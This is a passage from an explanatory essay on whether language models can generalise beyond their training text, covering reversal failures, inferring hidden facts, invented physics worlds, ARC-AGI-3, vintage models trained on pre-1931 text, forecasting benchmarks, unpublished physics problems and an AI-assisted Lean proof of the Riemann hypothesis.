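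Changing the training can largely remove the problem, which suggests that it comes from always predicting in one direction. On one reversal task, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, and 0 per cent for Llama. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact, which also greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

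Golovneva and colleagues point out that more text in the usual order wouldn't solve the problem, because some facts are so rare that even the whole internet may state them in only one direction. Famous facts appear in both directions, so a model can answer questions about them in either direction without being able to reverse a fact it has seen in only one.

Written reasoning might help a current model with some of these questions. Asked who directed a film, it could list plausible directors and check each one in the direction it had learned, from director to film. This works only if the list includes the right name, and nothing about an invented film would suggest Daphne Barrington. Experiments that fine-tune a recent reasoning model on new facts and test it without search would show how much of the problem remains.

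### Facts that no document states

Models can sometimes work out a fact that isn't in any sentence they trained on, which is surprising given how badly they reverse a single sentence. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one task, they replaced a city's name with a meaningless label and fine-tuned a model on statements of the distance between that city and others. The statements gave no other information about the city.

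Suppose an unknown city is about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid. The distance from London puts it on a circle around London. The circle around Berlin crosses the first at two points, and the distance from Madrid identifies the right one, which is Paris. During training, the model saw such distances in separate documents, and its only task was to predict the text. Afterwards, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, it could name the city and answer other questions about it.

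One explanation is that identifying the label with Paris lowers the loss efficiently. The model already has a lot of information about Paris's location, so a single association improves its predictions of every distance. This is a small-scale example of the argument about modelling the world, and here the researchers could check that the model had found the right hidden cause.

In another task, the model was trained only on pairs of numbers, $x$ and $f(x)$. It could then describe the function $f$ and compute its inverse, working back from output to input. This kind of reversal failed with Daphne Barrington. A model that has identified the rule "multiply by three" can use what it knows about arithmetic to undo it, but no rule leads from a film to an invented director.

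Joining two facts that a model learned separately is a different skill. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network activated features for Texas and used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the network combined two facts, although it also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Both facts are very common in text, and it may be much harder to join two facts that each appeared only a few times. In the Paris experiment, by contrast, many observations supported one conclusion, so every document pushed the model towards it.

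### Invented physical worlds

In the tests so far, the researchers either stated the new rule or trained the model on many examples of it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) instead gave three models 10 to 12 everyday observations from a world with different physics and left them to find the rules. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration ($F=mv$ instead of $F=ma$). A block moves at full speed the moment somebody pulls it and stops the moment they let go, and objects fall at a steady speed.

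Each trial had four stages, and the model began each one in a new session with only its earlier written answers:

1. **Induction.** Find a small set of rules that explains the observations.
2. **Formulation.** Rewrite the rules precisely enough for somebody else to apply them.
3. **Prediction.** Use them to predict what happens in new situations, mostly with numbers.
4. **Review.** Look for mistakes in the earlier stages.

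To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and, in two of the worlds, organise its rules well. Zhang reported the review separately. The second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent per second.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
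|---|---|---|---|
| $F=mv$ | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These pass rates understate how well the models did the physics. In the $F=mv$ world, GPT-5.5 got the rules and predictions right in all five trials, and it failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Claude found the right rules every time but twice lost or distorted one when rewriting them. The prompts also banned terms such as "acceleration" and "friction", and a model failed if it used one, even to say that it didn't apply.

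Gemini's failures are harder to interpret. Zhang reports that it returned to $F=ma$ in four of its five trials in the first world, but in three of those four it then made correct predictions using only the rules it had written. Those predictions should have been wrong if the rules were Newton's, so the rules were probably incomplete or mixed. The strict pass mark doesn't distinguish such rules from a complete return to ordinary physics.

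Decay World gives the clearest evidence that familiar physics interfered. Of 60 numerical predictions, none had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Most often, a model had treated energy as the quantity that decays and calculated everything else from that. For example, a spring with an initial swing of 10 centimetres should swing 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If its energy shrank by 1 per cent per second instead, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres, because energy depends on the square of the swing. The models had described the decay correctly in words but then calculated with relations from the real world. Similarly, the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues predicted well without a law it could apply elsewhere.

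The models also usually missed their own mistakes. In trials with an error in the first three stages, they reported finding none in 5 of 6 in the $F=mv$ world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's and 10 of 15 in Decay World.

With five trials for each model and world, small differences between models mean little. It would also help to know how often the same models pass an equally strict test in ordinary physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a design that includes this comparison, with one normal scene and others that each change one law.

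### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to gather even the observations itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as a set of small interactive environments, similar to simple video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a model has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as success and then achieve it. When the test appeared in March 2026, humans could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

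The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, the scoring compares the number of actions it took, including actions taken to explore, with a human baseline. A model that finishes a level after long trial and error gets little credit. Scores such as under 1 per cent or 70 per cent are therefore not the percentage of levels that a model solved.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Whatever prevented models from learning unfamiliar rules in March was not a permanent limit of systems built on next-token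 training.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from next-token training. The same model gained 30 points when the setup changed, so a large part of its final score depends on how it was run. A setup can affect how a model receives the state of the game, how much of its earlier reasoning it keeps, and how long it can think before acting. Reasoning time also matters on simpler tests. GPT-5.4 scored 89 per cent on the scrambled alphabet at low effort and 99 per cent at high effort.

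Post-training probably contributed a lot to the standard score too. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for exploring, remembering what it has tried and reaching a goal in few steps. Ordinary text gives it little practice in these skills. Once the test's format was public, developers could also have built similar games for training, though that wouldn't give a model the rules of the hidden games. On earlier versions of the test, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems that did all their task-specific learning on each puzzle during the test could outperform pretrained models.

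Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would help to separate these contributions, but this is difficult with games because base models tend to continue a transcript instead of trying to win. A low score could therefore mean that the base model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but doesn't use it. Briefly fine-tuning it on unrelated games, just enough for it to play at all, would help to show which explanation is right.

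## Questions whose answers were not in the training text

Researchers can rarely prove that a model's training text contained nothing like a new game or puzzle, however strange it looks. They can be more confident that a later invention is absent from the training text of a vintage model, which is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. For example, Chester Carlson patented the process behind the photocopier in 1942, so a model trained only on text from before 1931 would have to work out the process for itself. Researchers could still grade its attempt because they know how a photocopier works.

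### Hindsight in modern models

It would be much easier to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* with 900 wars, battles and other events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, the model gave the right answer, "no", only 72 per cent of the time. The best prompt, which made the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates, raised this to 90 per cent.

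Later knowledge is harder to suppress when it affects an answer indirectly. On questions about outcomes that depended on an event after the cutoff, GPT-4o chose the right answer about half the time, and only a quarter of the time when told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning led the model to recall the facts it was supposed to ignore.

Hindsight can also make a model seem a better judge of theories than it is. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival ideas, such as Einstein's account of mass and Lorentz's aether, and asked which of the two was a reinterpretation. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names and 48 per cent when neutral labels replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy held up only for relativity, because its formula is recognisable whatever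 symbols are used. But accuracy fell just as sharply on two made-up episodes, which the model can't have read about. Hindsight therefore seems to explain only part of the fall, and meaningful names seem to help in other ways too.

### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a vintage model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a modern twin, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web.

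One of their tests measured how much talkie's predictions were upset by nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is the training loss in different units:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}.$$

A 100-byte description with a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte would take 120 bits to encode using the model's predictions. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

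*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913, on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on text about all periods, showed no such rise, so descriptions of later events aren't harder to predict in general. But a model with a 1930 cutoff would give "television" and "NATO" a low probability whatever had happened since. The rise therefore shows that the cutoff works, but it is little evidence about foresight. To test foresight, researchers could compare two descriptions that use the same words but give different outcomes, and check whether the model assigns the true one a higher probability.

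Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models, whose training text predates digital computers, could learn to program. Each prompt contained some Python functions as examples, followed by a new problem, and the researchers measured how often a model solved the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Vintage models did far worse than modern models trained on text that includes code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

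In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that moves them back. It did so by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but talkie was allowed 100 attempts, and a model with a 1 per cent chance of making the right change by luck on each attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate on a single attempt would be more informative.

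### The same network with different reading

On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its modern twin at understanding language and handling numbers, but worse on knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930, the knowledge gap roughly halved. They suspect that differences in subject matter and badly scanned text explain much of the rest. In their experiments, models learned 30 per cent as efficiently from the output of conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

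When the questions come from talkie's own period, it beats the twin. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. One way of scoring them is to check whether a model gives a genuine answer from the period a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones:

| Type of question | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
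| Fill in a missing phrase or sentence | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Write as a particular kind of author | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Some of talkie's lead may come from training on the source texts. Underwood and colleagues checked four modern models for memorisation and found no signs of it, but they didn't check talkie, and both projects drew on the work of the same organisation, which publishes digitised library books. Even so, the two comparisons together fit the evidence on rare facts. The networks had the same design and training objective, and each did best on questions about the period its training text covered.

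### How later text gets into an old corpus

A vintage model gives a clean test only if its corpus contains no text from after the cutoff. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronistic phrases, but later text can still get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through modern documents with the wrong date.

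Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to library records. A journal's recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text from before 1914. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 in this way.

They also asked several vintage models to explain historical events and give the year. The conversational version of talkie got both right for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff and none after it. When the year was ignored, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. Low scores on later events are hard to interpret for weaker models. The base version of TypewriterLM got both the explanation and the year right for only 0.9 per cent of events from before 1914, many of which were presumably in its training text, so its failure on later events doesn't show that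 they were missing from its corpus.

Post-training can bring in modern ideas even when the corpus contains no modern text. Claude models graded talkie's replies and took part in the artificial conversations it learned from, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in a historical source passage. The base model is the safer choice for a test of discovery, though it is harder to question.

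### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A developer would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?") that Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI.

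The model would have a good deal to start from. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would still have to come up with the idea that matter curves spacetime and find the equations for it.

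Graders could check such a theory against numbers. In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit is

$$\Delta\phi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 over the 415 orbits in a century, with nothing left to adjust. But the figure of 43 was already in print, so a model could tune a wrong theory to match it. Starlight passing the Sun would be a stricter check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend it by 0.83 arcseconds, while the finished theory gives about 1.75. A model that repeated the best text available would therefore give the wrong answer.

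Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an earlier cutoff by training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla hoped that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The prompts described Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model's best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. According to Zhang Jiaxin, whose article draws on a feature in *Nature*, the model usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

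Even the best answer is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, so the model could have adapted an idea from its corpus. A real advance would have linked each pulse's energy to the light's frequency, a link that explains why brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones. The lift experiment also already contains much of the insight behind general relativity. Modern knowledge may also have leaked into the model, because Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900, Hla's published pre-1900 model, learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models wrote freely.

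### Whether language models can make the jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally unable to pass a test like this. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, induction infers a rule from many cases and results, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis that would explain an observation. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms, so Zahavy concludes that he must have used abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's axioms, but thinks it would need something like a physical simulation of the world to come up with the axioms themselves.

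The historical part of this argument is persuasive. The part about language models is weaker, because it infers what a trained network can do from how it was trained, much as people do when they conclude that a text predictor can't have beliefs. Treutlein and colleagues found that a model could identify an unnamed city as Paris from distances scattered across its training data, which is a simple case of abduction. But that model already had the concept of Paris, while a model that had to come up with curved spacetime wouldn't start with the concept.

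Vintage models are so weak that their failures would not settle the question. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, talkie scored 49.8 per cent, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 48.8. Nobody would expect GPT-2 XL to derive the orbit of Mercury, even if its training text had covered relativity. The modern twin would be a useful control. If it couldn't do the derivation after training on modern accounts of the theory, researchers could not attribute talkie's failure to the answer being new. A success by a vintage model of any size would be informative, once researchers had ruled out leaks.

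In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger vintage model, at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that over a trillion tokens of historical text could support one at the level of the original ChatGPT. In September, talkie was still the best vintage model on *Chronologic*'s probability scores. Even the planned models would be far less capable than current ones, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

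*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also suggests testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, much like the invented physics described earlier. If a system found simple theories in those worlds and rediscovered old ones from history, but found nothing comparable in today's physics, the reason might be that few simple, testable theories are left to find.

### Forecasting

Forecasting allows researchers to run the same kind of test on the newest models. Nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast, so no corpus can contain it, and people can answer the same questions on the same day. The usual measure is the Brier score,

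$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Like the training loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities score best on average. Forecasters also score better if they can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 per cent of the events in a set will happen. A forecaster who says 30 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, where lower is better. Another gives a quarter of the events a 90 per cent chance and the rest a 10 per cent chance. If also perfectly calibrated, that forecaster scores 0.09.

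The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, which compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In its October 2025 results, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where scores are adjusted for question difficulty and lower is better. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so these scores are a baseline for judging newer systems.

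Good forecasting shows that a model can weigh evidence about an outcome that no text has recorded. It requires less originality than the relativity test, because the question already names the possible outcomes. A forecaster can often do well by finding how frequently similar events have happened.

### Unpublished physics calculations

Current models have also answered research questions whose answers nobody had published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many are variations on published work. One involves calculating a quantity from the theory of black holes in four dimensions, which an existing paper calculates in five. An author of that paper needed about a day to adapt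 the calculation and solve the resulting equations by computer.

The researchers gave each problem to five AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. All five could write and run programs, and each attempted the whole set once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
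| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers with search cost less than $3 per problem on average. It missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depended on a loose reading of the question.

When the specialists checked several other apparent mistakes by Astra, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected ones. This is good evidence that Astra was calculating and not just predicting what an expert would write, since the experts had originally written different answers.

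The problems test new combinations of known methods. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and deliberately left out important open questions. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, yet search made little difference, so the leading models have apparently memorised much of that literature. The researchers can't completely rule out leaks, because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

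Weaker models reused known solutions without adapting them to the question. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without changing them to four, just as earlier models repeated the solution to the famous chameleon puzzle after its numbers had changed. Even Opus made a similar error when it could search, taking its starting values from a relevant paper instead of the question. Without search, it used the right values.

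Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-posed calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to easier but equally interesting ones when they get stuck. They describe this as an impression they can't quantify.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Until November 2026, no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification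 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions.

The ability to build a proof generalised here, not the ability to guess whether the hypothesis was true. Most mathematicians already expected it to be true, so a model that only followed the text could have produced that answer years earlier. A disproof is better evidence that a system can go against its training text. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the experiment with planetary orbits, told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress. The AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

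### What other methods added to next-token training

These systems had much more than next-token training, and *TheoPhysEval* doesn't include a base model, which would help separate the contribution of next-token training from the rest. The results without search suggest that next-token training supplied a lot of background knowledge, since that stage includes most of the text a model is trained on.

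Written reasoning lets a model build on intermediate results, which a long calculation requires, but its length doesn't explain the differences between models. With search, GPT-6 Astra produced about 18,000 tokens of output per physics problem, while DeepSeek produced about 460,000 and solved far fewer problems. Reinforcement learning can make a model's steps more reliable by rewarding answers that pass a check, and many answers in mathematics and physics can be checked. How much this training contributed to either result is unknown.

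The amount of human help varied. The physicists posed each problem precisely but gave no hints afterwards. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But expert guidance isn't always necessary. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved several important open problems in mathematics, including the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that some people prompting such agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

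Proof checking can turn an unreliable source of steps into a reliable proof. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Without checking, the chance that the whole proof is correct is about 0.004 per cent. If the model is right only half the time, but a program checks each step and allows up to 20 independent attempts at it, the chance of completing a correct proof is 99.9 per cent. A checked proof is therefore certain in a way that the model's unchecked answers aren't, and it doesn't show that those answers are usually true. The program only rejects bad steps, so the good ones in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis still had to come from Claude or Alpöge.
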